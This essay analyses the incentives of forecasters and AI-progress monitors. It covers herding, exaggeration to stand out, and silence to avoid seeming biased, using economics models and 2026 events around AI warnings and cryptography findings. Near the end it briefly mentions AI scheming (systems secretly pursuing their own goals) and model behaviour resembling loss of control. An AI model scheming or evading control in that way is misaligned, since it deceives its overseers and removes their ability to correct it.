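Monitors cannot copy reports they have not seen. The psychologist Irving Janis, who blamed several American foreign-policy failures on groups' desire for consensus, recommended that advisers report to the leader without the others listening. In the yes-or-no model, private reporting is as accurate as the ten independent monitors (98%) if the prior is 40%.

At a prior of 5%, sealed reports achieve nothing, because all ten monitors would write "no". Each would hide a positive signal even if it were the only one reporting. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that when the audience starts out fairly sure, a few experts should speak openly first, and the rest should submit sealed reports once opinion is close to evenly divided.

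Monitors would also have to submit their findings before discussing them. Valsecchi describes a model by Visser and Swank in which committee members confer in private and then vote. Concern for reputation leads the members to present a united front and can distort their decision. If some care much more about reputation than others, members also manipulate what they tell each other in private. A joint statement by monitors could be distorted in the same way, and its readers would not see the disagreements behind it.

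Removing the authors' names seems to go further, because a report that nobody can trace cannot damage anyone's reputation. But it also prevents readers from giving more weight to more accurate monitors. Suppose a monitor that is right 90% of the time says "yes" and two that are right 60% of the time say "no". At a prior of 50%, a reader who knows which monitor gave each answer should put the probability of acceleration at 80%, while a reader who sees the same answers unsigned should put it at 29%.

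Anonymity may not change what forecasters report, either. The Survey of Professional Forecasters releases individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names, and Gemmi and Valchev still found signs that its members were trying to stand out. One possible reason is that forecasters submit the same figures they give their clients. This evidence comes from one survey and concerns exaggeration, so anonymity might still reduce herding. Monitors of AI progress would find it harder to stay anonymous, because so few of them have access to a laboratory's internal data that readers could often guess who had written a report.

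## Exaggerating to stand out

A monitor that agrees with everyone else has to share the credit for being right. If most of the credit goes to whoever comes closest to the truth, a monitor may earn more by publishing a more extreme number than it believes. It may also exaggerate because able experts tend to hold stronger views, so readers can take a strong view as a sign of ability.

### A prize for the closest forecast

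*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows that competition for credit can make forecasts diverge even when the forecasters agree. In the paper's model, forecasters share all their information and know the true odds. Some clients follow each forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that AI progress next year has a 10% chance of slowing, a 70% chance of keeping its pace and a 20% chance of doubling its pace. Those who pick the right outcome split a prize equally. If all 100 predict a steady pace, each can expect 0.7% of the prize, but one who switches to "doubling" has a 20% chance of winning all of it. Others will also switch until ten predict a slowdown, 70 a steady pace and 20 a doubling. Each then expects 1% of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. A reader would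 conclude from these predictions that the forecasters disagree widely, even though they all hold the same view.

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen study a contest in which forecasters also have private evidence. Very many of them publish at the same time, and those who turn out to be exactly right share the prize. Each wants a number that is likely to be right but that few rivals have chosen, so each picks the m that maximizes

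(probability that the truth is m, given the signal) / (share of rivals who publish m when the truth is m)

Reporting a surprising number has an advantage because honest estimates fall short of surprising outcomes. In the earlier example, the audience expects no speed-up (μ = 1), the monitor's evidence points to a doubling (s = 2), and expectation and evidence are equally precise. If the true speed-up is 2, honest rivals' estimates average only 1.5, so few of them will share the prize, whereas if it is 1, their estimates cluster around 1 and more of them will share it.

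When every forecaster puts the same weight C on the signal, nobody gains by changing it only if νC² + τC = τ, where ν is the precision of the prior and τ that of the signal. This gives

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν

With equal precision, C is about 0.62 and the monitor publishes 1.62, compared with an honest figure of 1.5 and a shaded figure of 1.25. Moving from 1.5 to 1.62 lowers the monitor's chance of being exactly right by about 5%, but reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize by about 10%.

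The monitor's best number depends on what its rivals publish. If they were all honest, the monitor should publish its raw signal, 2. If they all published their raw signals, their numbers would centre on the truth wherever it lay, so no number would be less crowded than another, and the monitor should publish its honest forecast, 1.5. In equilibrium, where each forecaster's choice is the best response to everyone else's, the monitor publishes 1.62.

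| Honest weight on a signal of 2 | Shaded estimate, if the audience trusts it | Honest estimate | Contest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 1.91 |

C is always larger than the honest weight but smaller than 1, so the monitor exaggerates but never goes beyond its signal. The exaggeration is proportionally greatest when the evidence is weakest. With an honest weight of 0.2, the contest nearly doubles the reported surprise, from 0.2 to 0.39.

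Unlike simple shading, this exaggeration continues even when readers understand it, because the prize depends on the published number and not on what readers infer. Someone who knew both precisions could work back from 1.62 to the signal of 2, and the monitor would still have no reason to change its forecast. Outsiders seldom know the precisions, though, so they usually can't recover the signal.

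Readers who average many forecasts may even benefit, because exaggeration offsets the extra weight that averaging gives to the shared prior. In the example, with all standard deviations at 0.5, a single contest forecast has an expected squared error about 6% higher than an honest one. But the average of ten contest forecasts with independent signals has an expected squared error about a third lower than the average of ten honest ones.

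The incentive to exaggerate also requires many competitors. If the monitor had one honest rival and the closer forecast won, its best forecast in this example would be 1.50, almost exactly the honest estimate. Few organizations can measure acceleration inside a laboratory, so the formula for very many contestants probably overstates their incentive.

### Strong views as a sign of ability

In the simplest models of reputation, experts know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider experts who know their own ability. An able expert rightly puts more weight on the evidence and so ends up further from the prior.

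Suppose half of all monitors are able, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.25, and half are weak, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The prior still has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After a signal of 2, an able monitor's honest estimate is 1.8, while a weak monitor's is 1.2. The audience assumes that published estimates are honest and, once it learns the true value, judges how likely the monitor is to be able. A weak monitor that received a signal of 2 can expect this probability to average 35% if it publishes 1.2 and 65% if it publishes 1.8.

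Checking the outcome doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate. The weak monitor thinks there is about a 67% chance that the true speed-up is above 1. If it is, a high estimate makes the monitor look well informed, since weak monitors should have stayed close to 1. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in the normal model, an expert who knows their own ability always wants to exaggerate when the audience assumes the published estimate is the expert's honest belief.

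The result depends on whether readers treat the report as the expert's raw signal or as the expert's belief. If they treat it as the signal, the expert still wants to move it toward the prior, although in one of the paper's examples this incentive is weaker for more able experts. "Our tests showed a doubling" is close to a signal, while "we think progress has doubled" is a belief. The same monitor could therefore have a reason to understate its measurements and overstate its conclusions.

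A rational audience would not take either at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that once readers allow for experts' motives, the distortions cannot all run in one direction. For example, monitors might credibly say only whether their estimate is above or below 1. With the two types just described, readers who hear "above" should infer an average of about 1.27, which is higher than the weak monitor's estimate of 1.2 and lower than the able monitor's 1.8. In equilibrium, the desire to look able therefore makes the ablest experts appear more cautious than they are.

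Exaggeration lasts longer when the audience has less information. Ottaviani and Sørensen point to a model by Prendergast and Stole (1996) in which the audience sees an expert's decisions but never learns the truth. Managers in that model overreact to new information early in their careers to look like quick learners. Later they resist new information, because changing course would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. A monitor of AI progress could do the same, announcing acceleration on thin evidence and then defending the claim after better data had weakened it. Exaggeration also persists in a model by Zitzewitz (2001) in which the audience rates forecasters with a simple statistical technique instead of full Bayesian reasoning.

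### Testing for exaggeration

Researchers can test for exaggeration without seeing a forecaster's private evidence by checking whether errors (forecast minus outcome) rise or fall with the forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues did this with the *Business Week* growth forecasts. Honest forecasters' errors should be unrelated to anything they knew when they published, including the forecast itself. Errors that rise with the forecasts indicate exaggeration, and errors that fall as the forecasts rise indicate shading.

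In the example, the truth averages 1.5 after a signal of 2. A contest forecast of 1.62 is 0.62 above the prior and on average 0.12 too high, so the error (forecast minus truth) rises by about 0.19 for each unit the forecast is above the prior. This slope is −1 for a shaded estimate of 1.25, which is 0.25 above the prior and on average 0.25 too low, and zero for an honest forecaster.

The test has to account for what was publicly known. Suppose everyone expects a speed-up of 1 at one laboratory and 3 at another. Most of the variation in forecasts then comes from these shared expectations, which neither motive distorts, and this variation can hide exaggeration in the rest. Researchers usually measure public knowledge by the consensus, which is the average of earlier forecasts.

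Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a simpler test that measures how often forecasts overshoot. A forecast above the consensus overshoots if it also exceeds the outcome, and one below the consensus overshoots if it falls short of the outcome. The test averages the overshoot rates of the two groups, which should give 50% if forecasts are honest. After a signal of 2 in the example, a contest forecast would overshoot 63% of the time and a shaded one 24%.

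Averaging the two shares keeps shocks that affect everyone from biasing the test. If an unexpected recession lowers profits across an industry, perhaps 80% of the forecasts above the consensus will prove too high and only 20% of those below it too low, but the average is still 50%.

### Stock analysts

Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts' earnings forecasts differed from the consensus by more than the analysts' private information justified. Using forecasts in the I/B/E/S database, Zitzewitz estimated that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4 on average. An analyst whose honest estimate was five cents a share above the consensus would therefore publish one 12 cents above it. Analysts also differed greatly in skill. The future forecasts of the top 10% contained about six times as much new information as those of the bottom 40%, so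 analysts presumably had much to gain from looking like one of the best.

These results are hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' finding that young analysts stay near the consensus and risk their jobs when they leave it. Both can be true if analysts exaggerate on average but insecure ones exaggerate less. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) supports this reading, since it finds strong herding among analysts who have just changed employer. The evidence from brokerage mergers in *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* challenges the results more directly, because it suggests that analysts in general have an incentive to herd.

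Cohn and Juergens (2014) find no evidence that career concerns cause either distortion. They estimate that when one analyst publishes a forecast a cent above another's latest figure, the other raises their own forecast by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. More reputable analysts have more influence. Analysts could respond this way simply because they learn from each other.

### Economic forecasters

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 20 years of forecasts of American economic growth from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The consensus beat virtually every individual forecaster, so someone who cared only about accuracy could have done better by copying it. Yet many forecasters regularly published figures far from it. The model predicts that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest, and the differences between industries fitted this. *Professional Forecasts of Interest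 Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) likewise found that independent economists on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel made more radical forecasts than those at financial institutions. Independent economists presumably need publicity more.

Career stage matters too, but the evidence conflicts. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, which used two decades of *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts, found that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. This fits an account in which established forecasters are freer to take risks, but it is the opposite of Prendergast and Stole's prediction that the young overreact most.

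*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's analysis on a different survey and contradicted the original findings. The paper suggests that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain the conflicting results. The second survey's anonymity is an obvious possibility, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemmi and Valchev found exaggeration in that survey too.

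*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, by Allayioti and Garratt, examines forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, using data up to December 2024. Most currencies had an average of 40–50 forecasters, and most forecasters worked for investment banks. On the overshooting test of Bernhardt and colleagues, about 77% of forecasters leaned toward exaggeration. The regression test showed no clear pattern in about half of cases, but exaggeration was more common in the rest. At a horizon of six months, for instance, 89% of those forecasting the pound exaggerated significantly and none shaded significantly.

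Another of Allayioti and Garratt's tests seemed to show herding, the opposite of exaggeration. Forecasters who started above the consensus usually lowered their next forecast, and nearly nine in ten made revisions of this kind. The share fell to less than half when Allayioti and Garratt assumed that forecasters knew only an older consensus. A forecaster whose first number was too high by accident would also tend to lower it later, so these revisions are weak evidence of herding.

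### Strategy or honest overconfidence

All these tests detect forecasts that are too extreme, but they can't distinguish a forecaster who exaggerates strategically from one who sincerely overrates the evidence. In the currency data, when the average forecast of a currency's change over the next month rose by one percentage point, the actual change rose by at most about 0.17 points. Over horizons of up to six months, more than 90% of the individual forecasters did worse than someone who assumed no change. They may have exaggerated to impress clients, or believed in methods that didn't work. Allayioti and Garratt lean toward explaining the forecasts by noise, differences in outlook and overreaction.

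Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) offer a psychological explanation for a similar pattern in economic and financial forecasts, one that doesn't assume forecasters are trying to look clever. They found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus forecast underreacts to the news that forecasters receive on average. Because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence, the average can move too little even though every individual moves too far.

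Gemmi and Valchev found that the Federal Reserve's staff did not make the same errors in their confidential forecasts, which supports the strategic explanation. But the staff may be better forecasters, which would produce the same difference. Such patterns also may not last. Eva and Winkler, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, argue that regressions of this kind often perform poorly on new data and could not have helped anyone improve forecasts at the time. A reader who scaled down monitors' estimates by a factor taken from past errors might therefore make them less accurate.

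There is good evidence that some forecasts are too extreme, but less is known about why forecasters make them. The reason may matter little to readers deciding how far to trust a published forecast. It matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because changing the rewards for forecasters will not correct a sincere mistake.

### People who call rare events

Audiences encourage exaggeration if they treat one spectacular success as proof of skill. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey.

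The running example shows why. Suppose two monitors have equally good evidence, but one publishes honest estimates and the other publishes raw signals. The true speed-up exceeds 2 in only 2.3% of cases. The monitor that publishes raw signals will predict 64% of these cases, and the honest monitor will predict 6%. But the raw signals have twice the expected squared error, and 82% of their predictions of a speed-up above 2 will be wrong. Anyone who judged the monitors only on laboratories where the speed of progress had more than doubled would therefore choose the worse forecaster.

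*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that in the *Wall Street Journal* data, the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events (six) had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5% against 17.4% for the others. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the last period studied, when he correctly predicted high inflation while the consensus forecast was low. He attributed this forecast to a visit to a Californian company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

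Christina Fang warns, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, that awards for the forecaster of the year may go to "a procession of cranks". Denrell goes further and concludes that one can infer nothing about competence from a successful bold prediction, which is too strong as a general rule. Able forecasters also publish more extreme numbers, because they have good reason to trust their evidence, and Clement and Tse found that bold analysts were more accurate than those who herded. A correct extreme forecast could come from an able forecaster or a crank, and only the rest of the person's record can show which. The worst forecaster in the data is also only one case.

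An audience needs more than forecasts that are accurate on average. If a precaution prevents a loss ten times its cost, a warning that proves right 18% of the time is worth acting on. The honest monitor could serve this audience better by publishing its probability that the speed-up exceeds 2, which would convey the danger even when its central estimate was 1.5.

### Monitors that compete for attention

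No study has measured how much contest-like rewards affect people who monitor AI progress, so we can only infer their exposure from how they work. Independent forecasters and commentators are probably the most exposed. Many of them use the same public data, they publish dates and numbers that anyone can compare, and the press can make one of them famous after a single success. Their readers resemble the occasional clients in Laster and colleagues' model. When a forecaster advises a few governments or companies for years, those clients are more like the ones in the model who track accuracy.

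This pressure would also affect sceptics. In a contest, a forecaster whose evidence pointed to progress at half the expected pace would publish 0.69 instead of their honest estimate of 0.75. Public debate about AI could then look more polarized than the participants' private views are.

Groups that test new models also compete to publish first. Other researchers can usually rerun a benchmark, which leaves little room to exaggerate the score, but its interpretation is much harder to check. Credit for being first works like the success bonus in the earlier alarm model, so a group can benefit from issuing a warning that is less likely to be right. A group that waits for better evidence also risks losing that credit to a rival.

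An evaluator with exclusive access to a laboratory's data has less reason to exaggerate. METR had few, if any, rivals with the same evidence when it assessed Anthropic, so it did not need an extreme number to be noticed. A government institute such as AISI also has secure funding and a reputation for impartiality to protect. Both could still gain from headlines when they compete for staff or political support, and neither can control which of its findings the press repeats.

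## Avoiding alarms for fear of seeming biased

If an audience suspects a monitor of wanting to raise alarms, being right does not remove the suspicion. A campaigner may want the public to worry about AI, and a company may want investors to think its technology is powerful, so either might announce acceleration whatever the evidence showed. An honest monitor that has found real signs of acceleration has to make the same announcement, so readers who think it competent may still wonder whether it would have said this regardless of the evidence.

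*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how people come to trust an adviser whose motives they don't know. The adviser earns trust by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually find it profitable to exploit that trust. Sobel assumes that an honest adviser tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) drops this assumption and finds that an honest adviser may lie to avoid sounding like a biased one. Morris's opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Saying so would make listeners suspect racism, so the social scientist may recommend the policy instead.

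### Suspicion after a correct alarm

Suppose 30% of monitors always sound the alarm. The other 70% are honest and warn only after a positive signal. Their signals are right 80% of the time. The prior probability of acceleration is 10%. If 1,000 monitors each watch a different laboratory, all 300 biased ones warn. Seventy of the honest ones are watching a laboratory that is accelerating, and 56 of these warn. The other 630 are watching one that is not, and 126 of these warn by mistake.

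| | Biased monitors | Honest monitors | Chance that the monitor is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 300 | 182 | 62% |
| Alarm, acceleration real | 30 | 56 | 35% |
| Alarm, no acceleration | 270 | 126 | 68% |
| No alarm | 0 | 518 | 0% |

After a correct warning, the suspicion that a monitor is biased rises above its initial 30%. A biased monitor always warns when acceleration is real, while an honest one misses it 20% of the time, so even a correct warning is slight evidence of bias. Silence removes all suspicion, even when it is a mistake.

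An honest monitor with a positive signal puts the chance of acceleration at 31%. If it warns, it can expect the audience's suspicion that it is biased to average 58%, and if it says nothing, that suspicion falls to zero. Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts, who want to look well informed, would report an unlikely event if they were sure of it. But this monitor would look more honest by keeping quiet even if it knew that the laboratory was accelerating.

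Biased monitors may also hold back to protect their own reputations. If they warned after every positive signal but only half of the negative ones, silence would no longer prove honesty, but it would lower suspicion from 30% to 18%. A false alarm would raise suspicion to 56%, and even a correct one would raise it to 33%. Morris proves that in every equilibrium where reports convey any information, silence improves the adviser's reputation and an alarm damages it, whatever happens afterwards.

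### Saving credibility for later

Morris's honest adviser wants the same decisions as the listener, now and in future. The adviser protects their reputation so that the listener will pay attention next time, not out of vanity or worry about a salary.

Suppose the audience takes a precaution whenever it thinks acceleration is more than 15% likely. An alarm from a monitor it thinks is 30% likely to be biased raises the probability from 10% to 18%, so the audience acts. A year later, the same monitor reports on a new question, where the probability again starts at 10%. If the monitor stayed silent the first time, an alarm now raises the probability to 31%. If it raised an alarm the first time and was right, a new alarm raises the probability to 17%. If that first alarm was false, a new one raises the probability only to 12%, so the audience ignores it.

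If both decisions are equally important, the honest monitor should still warn the first time. Silence becomes the better choice once the later decision is more than about 5.6 times as important as the present one, because it preserves the monitor's influence for the later decision. Even a monitor that cared only about preventing harm would make the same choice.

When some honest monitors withhold alarms, the alarms that are published look more suspicious. If honest monitors published only half of their positive signals, suspicion of bias would be 52% after a correct alarm and 81% after a false one, which would give the remaining honest monitors more reason to keep quiet. Morris proves that when the later decision matters enough, no report on the present decision can convey any information. So if honest advisers care more about looking honest, the audience can end up unable to recognise them.

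Morris can guarantee this collapse only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which is somewhat reassuring. An adviser who faces a grave decision today and expects only minor ones later will speak up. This is less reassuring for AI, because someone who expects AI systems to become steadily more powerful will always think the most important decision lies ahead, and could go on saving credibility for it year after year.

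If audiences ignored monitors' past reports, monitors would have no reason to fear seeming biased, but audiences would lose two benefits of keeping track that Morris identifies. Biased advisers restrain themselves (the discipline effect), and the listener gradually learns who is biased (the sorting effect). Keeping track can also lead honest advisers to withhold information, and any of these three effects can be the largest. If honest advisers would tell the truth anyway, keeping track can only help.

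### Which bias the audience suspects

The theory depends on readers suspecting a bias in one known direction. In Sobel's model, by contrast, the dishonest adviser wants the listener to do the opposite of what is right, and so gives false reports in both directions. Accurate reports then improve an adviser's reputation whatever their content, so an honest adviser has no reputational reason to lie.

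Readers may also suspect a monitor of playing down danger, especially if it is a laboratory's own risk team or an outside evaluator that depends on laboratories for access. Suppose 30% of monitors always reassured. Readers' estimate of the chance that a particular monitor was one of them would rise from 30% to 35% after a reassurance that proved right and to 68% after one that proved wrong, but would fall to zero after an alarm. An honest monitor that found no acceleration would therefore come under more suspicion for saying so, and could clear its name with a false alarm. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015), a counterpart to *Political Correctness*, shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations.

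Real audiences often suspect monitors of bias both toward and against warning. Suppose 15% of monitors always warn and 15% never do. Whether a monitor warns or not, being right lowers suspicion of bias from 30% to 21% and being wrong raises it to 52%, so concern for reputation again favors accuracy. But with a 10% prior, a monitor that gets a positive signal can expect suspicion of 42% if it warns and 31% if it doesn't, so it has a reason not to warn, like the expert who wants to look able. When reports can take many values instead of two, Morris expects monitors suspected of both biases to give moderate reports.

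### The charge that warnings are marketing

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Richard Seymour replied in Jacobin (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026) that insiders who talk this way are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves huge investment. Serazio made a similar charge in the business press (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026).

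The charge is more persuasive when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* that the TechCrunch editor Kirsten Korosec accepted that many researchers and executives are probably worried. But a company that says it has built something dangerous also tells investors it has built something powerful, and Korosec thought the market might value it more highly as a result. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. A company with worried employees and this incentive has little reason to restrain them, so the public will hear many warnings from it and can learn little from any one of them.

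There are several replies to the charge that such warnings are publicity. Coxon gave up a job, which makes it less likely that the warning was meant to promote the former employer. Korosec's colleague Anthony Ha considered the 10% figure a subjective guess with no calculation behind it, but still distinguished Coxon from executives who warn and stay in their jobs. Another colleague, Sean O'Kane, thought that recent incidents in which companies' own models behaved in unintended ways looked more like a loss of control than publicity. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. People trying to sell a product rarely ask the government to help slow it down. Thomas Edison, by contrast, used fear to sell electricity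 by warning people about his rival's alternating current while praising his own direct current.

The warnings may still have commercial motives, but all this suggests that some deserve more suspicion than others, with the most for an executive whose company is raising money and the least for someone who gave something up to leave their job. Morris's model covers only statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker. An honest adviser who can make a sacrifice that a biased one would not has another way to avoid seeming biased.

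A commercial motive doesn't make the warning false either. If every monitor were biased and always warned, the probability of acceleration would stay at 10% after an alarm. Suspicion of bias can therefore justify giving a warning no weight, but not treating it as evidence of safety, as people often do. The attention a warning receives is also poor evidence of whether it is true. More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, compared with about a million for a similar resignation from Anthropic that February. Lichtenberg points out that a belief can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true.

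### The charge of crying wolf

Critics also accuse AI safety advocates of raising false alarms. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a group that campaigns against AI's harms, Jones (2026) lists years of warnings about lost jobs and loss of control and says none has come true. He worries that inflated claims make people more suspicious and less able to judge. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has said, more mildly, that people begin to discount the predictions when companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end.

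If the accusation of false alarms is right, there should be dated predictions of disaster that failed. One safety advocate who had seen the accusation many times asked on Twitter for examples and received none that was both specific and clearly refuted. The closest was a 2023 report by a nonprofit, The Future Society, which proposed strict controls on AI models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations because they might threaten human existence if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released larger models by then, but the report proposed a precaution and did not predict a disaster without one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did predict in 2023 that AI would be smarter than people in five to 20 years. That range runs to 2043, so it is too early to call his prediction a false alarm.

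Katja Grace argues that many false alarms are justified because a false alarm does less harm than a missed disaster. She knows of nobody who predicted that an early GPT model would cause a catastrophe, but she regrets her habit of rushing to say so, because this implies that even one failed warning would be shameful.

These searches are weak evidence because fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, many of them sympathetic to its author, and neither search was systematic. Failed predictions are also hard to find because some prominent advocates decline to give dates, and a warning without a date cannot be proven wrong. On this account, the critics are wrong about the false alarms, but they can fairly complain that nobody can check such warnings.

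Scott Alexander's reply to the critics, in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, would hold even if they could list many false alarms. He imagines a doctor whose patient is experimenting with a new drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient starts laughing at the doctor. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was right to warn each time, because every drug is toxic at some dose and nobody knew which. Alexander argues that safety tests for ever larger AI models are similar. Critics said that advocates of the tests had worried needlessly about models trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ calculations, and should not be believed about 10²⁵.

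Suppose danger must begin at one of the next ten steps in size, each equally likely. The chance that it begins at the first is 10%. If the first five prove safe, the chance that it begins at the sixth rises to 20%, so the false alarms have made the next warning more urgent. The critics would presumably reject the assumption that danger must begin at one of these steps. If there is a 50% chance that none of the ten is dangerous, five safe steps reduce the overall chance of danger from 50% to 33%, and the critics are right to find that reassuring. But the chance that danger begins at the next step still rises, from 5% to 6.7%.

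Alexander accepts that the argument has limits. He invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. The risk does not grow from one election to the next, so her failed predictions count against her, and the more confident she was, the faster listeners should stop believing her. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to Penny's estimate of 90% and their own of close to zero. The listener starts at 45%, and after three uneventful Republican terms should be down to about 0.09%. Someone who had said 2% would have lost almost no credibility.

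This settles whether a cautious warner is accurate but doesn't address the suspicion of bias. In the earlier example, an honest monitor would sound five false alarms in a row only about three times in 10,000, so after five the audience would be almost certain of bias. But a cautious monitor with a low alarm threshold might do it every time, and readers who see only the alarms can't tell it from a biased one. Publishing the probability helps, as does publishing reassuring findings when the evidence supports them, because a monitor biased toward alarm would be reluctant to publish those.

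### Warnings between rival laboratories

Companies competing to build advanced AI have an extra reason to distrust each other's warnings, because a company that frightens its rival into slowing down gets ahead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

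Both laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold for acting on risk, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after the conditions that produced it have changed.

An example, separate from the paper's equations, shows how distrust adds to this. Suppose a safety project costs each laboratory 20 and prevents a loss of 100, and a laboratory that undertakes it alone also loses a lead worth 20. A laboratory will act together with its rival if the risk is above 20%, but will act alone only if the risk is above 40%. One laboratory gets a positive signal and puts the risk at 31%. It would act if its rival did, so it shares the evidence.

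If the laboratory ran one test and would have disclosed the result either way, the rival should also estimate the risk at 31%, and both should act. But the laboratory may have run ten tests and disclosed only an alarming one. When there is no danger, each test still has a 20% chance of a positive result, so ten tests will produce at least one 89% of the time. A positive result picked this way raises the estimated risk only from 10% to 11%. A rival that thinks the two possibilities equally likely should estimate the risk at about 15%. That is below the 20% it needs to act, so it carries on, and the laboratory that gave the warning does too.

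An honest laboratory loses credibility when its rival suspects it of disclosing evidence selectively. The ICML paper finds that selective disclosure meant to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence, and that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. The paper also proposes a simplified procedure for scoring early warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own).

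Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger. All the developers become more worried, but they continue because the rewards for winning haven't changed. Under some beliefs about their rivals, they speed up. They slow down only if the disaster is bad enough for governments to change those rewards, for instance by making developers liable for harm. So verification can repair trust between laboratories, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race.

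### When a company withholds its evidence

Morris's result applies to evidence that advisers cannot prove, such as an expert's overall judgement. If advisers can later prove what they saw, concern for reputation makes them more honest, because they would be caught if they lied. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, offers examples of both kinds of evidence.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks in detail. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether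 it recovers the keys and doesn't need to trust Anthropic's motives to accept the result. The AES result is harder to verify because, although a computer can check a formal proof, an expert still has to confirm that the right theorem was proved.

People were more suspicious by the time the company published its next findings. On 30 November, after a week of rumours that AI had broken the internet's encryption, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer, "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. In *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, Walsh (2026) accused people at Anthropic and OpenAI of deliberately spreading vague, ominous statements. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also played down the work, according to *Anthropic research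 does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026), published on 2 December.

That same day, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in systems now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Withholding the details made sense because they could help attackers, but it left outsiders with nothing to test.

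Outside corroboration had come on 3 December, two days before the joint statement, when Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that a discovery about algorithms in current use was both new and valid. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, he described it as "not in the same ballpark" as the work Anthropic had published that Monday. The NCSC has no AI models to sell, and it had just dismissed one cryptographic scare, so it clearly doesn't endorse every alarm.

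In the running example, an alarm from a monitor under 30% suspicion raises the probability of the event from 10% to 18%. If a second monitor with no known leaning and 80% accuracy independently agrees, the probability rises to 46%. Suspicion of the first monitor, which its alarm had raised to 62%, falls only to 53%. Even confirmation from a checker that never made mistakes would lower it only to 35%, the figure for any correct alarm. Corroboration is therefore much better evidence that a danger is real than of why a company mentioned it, but the motive matters far less once readers know that the danger is real.

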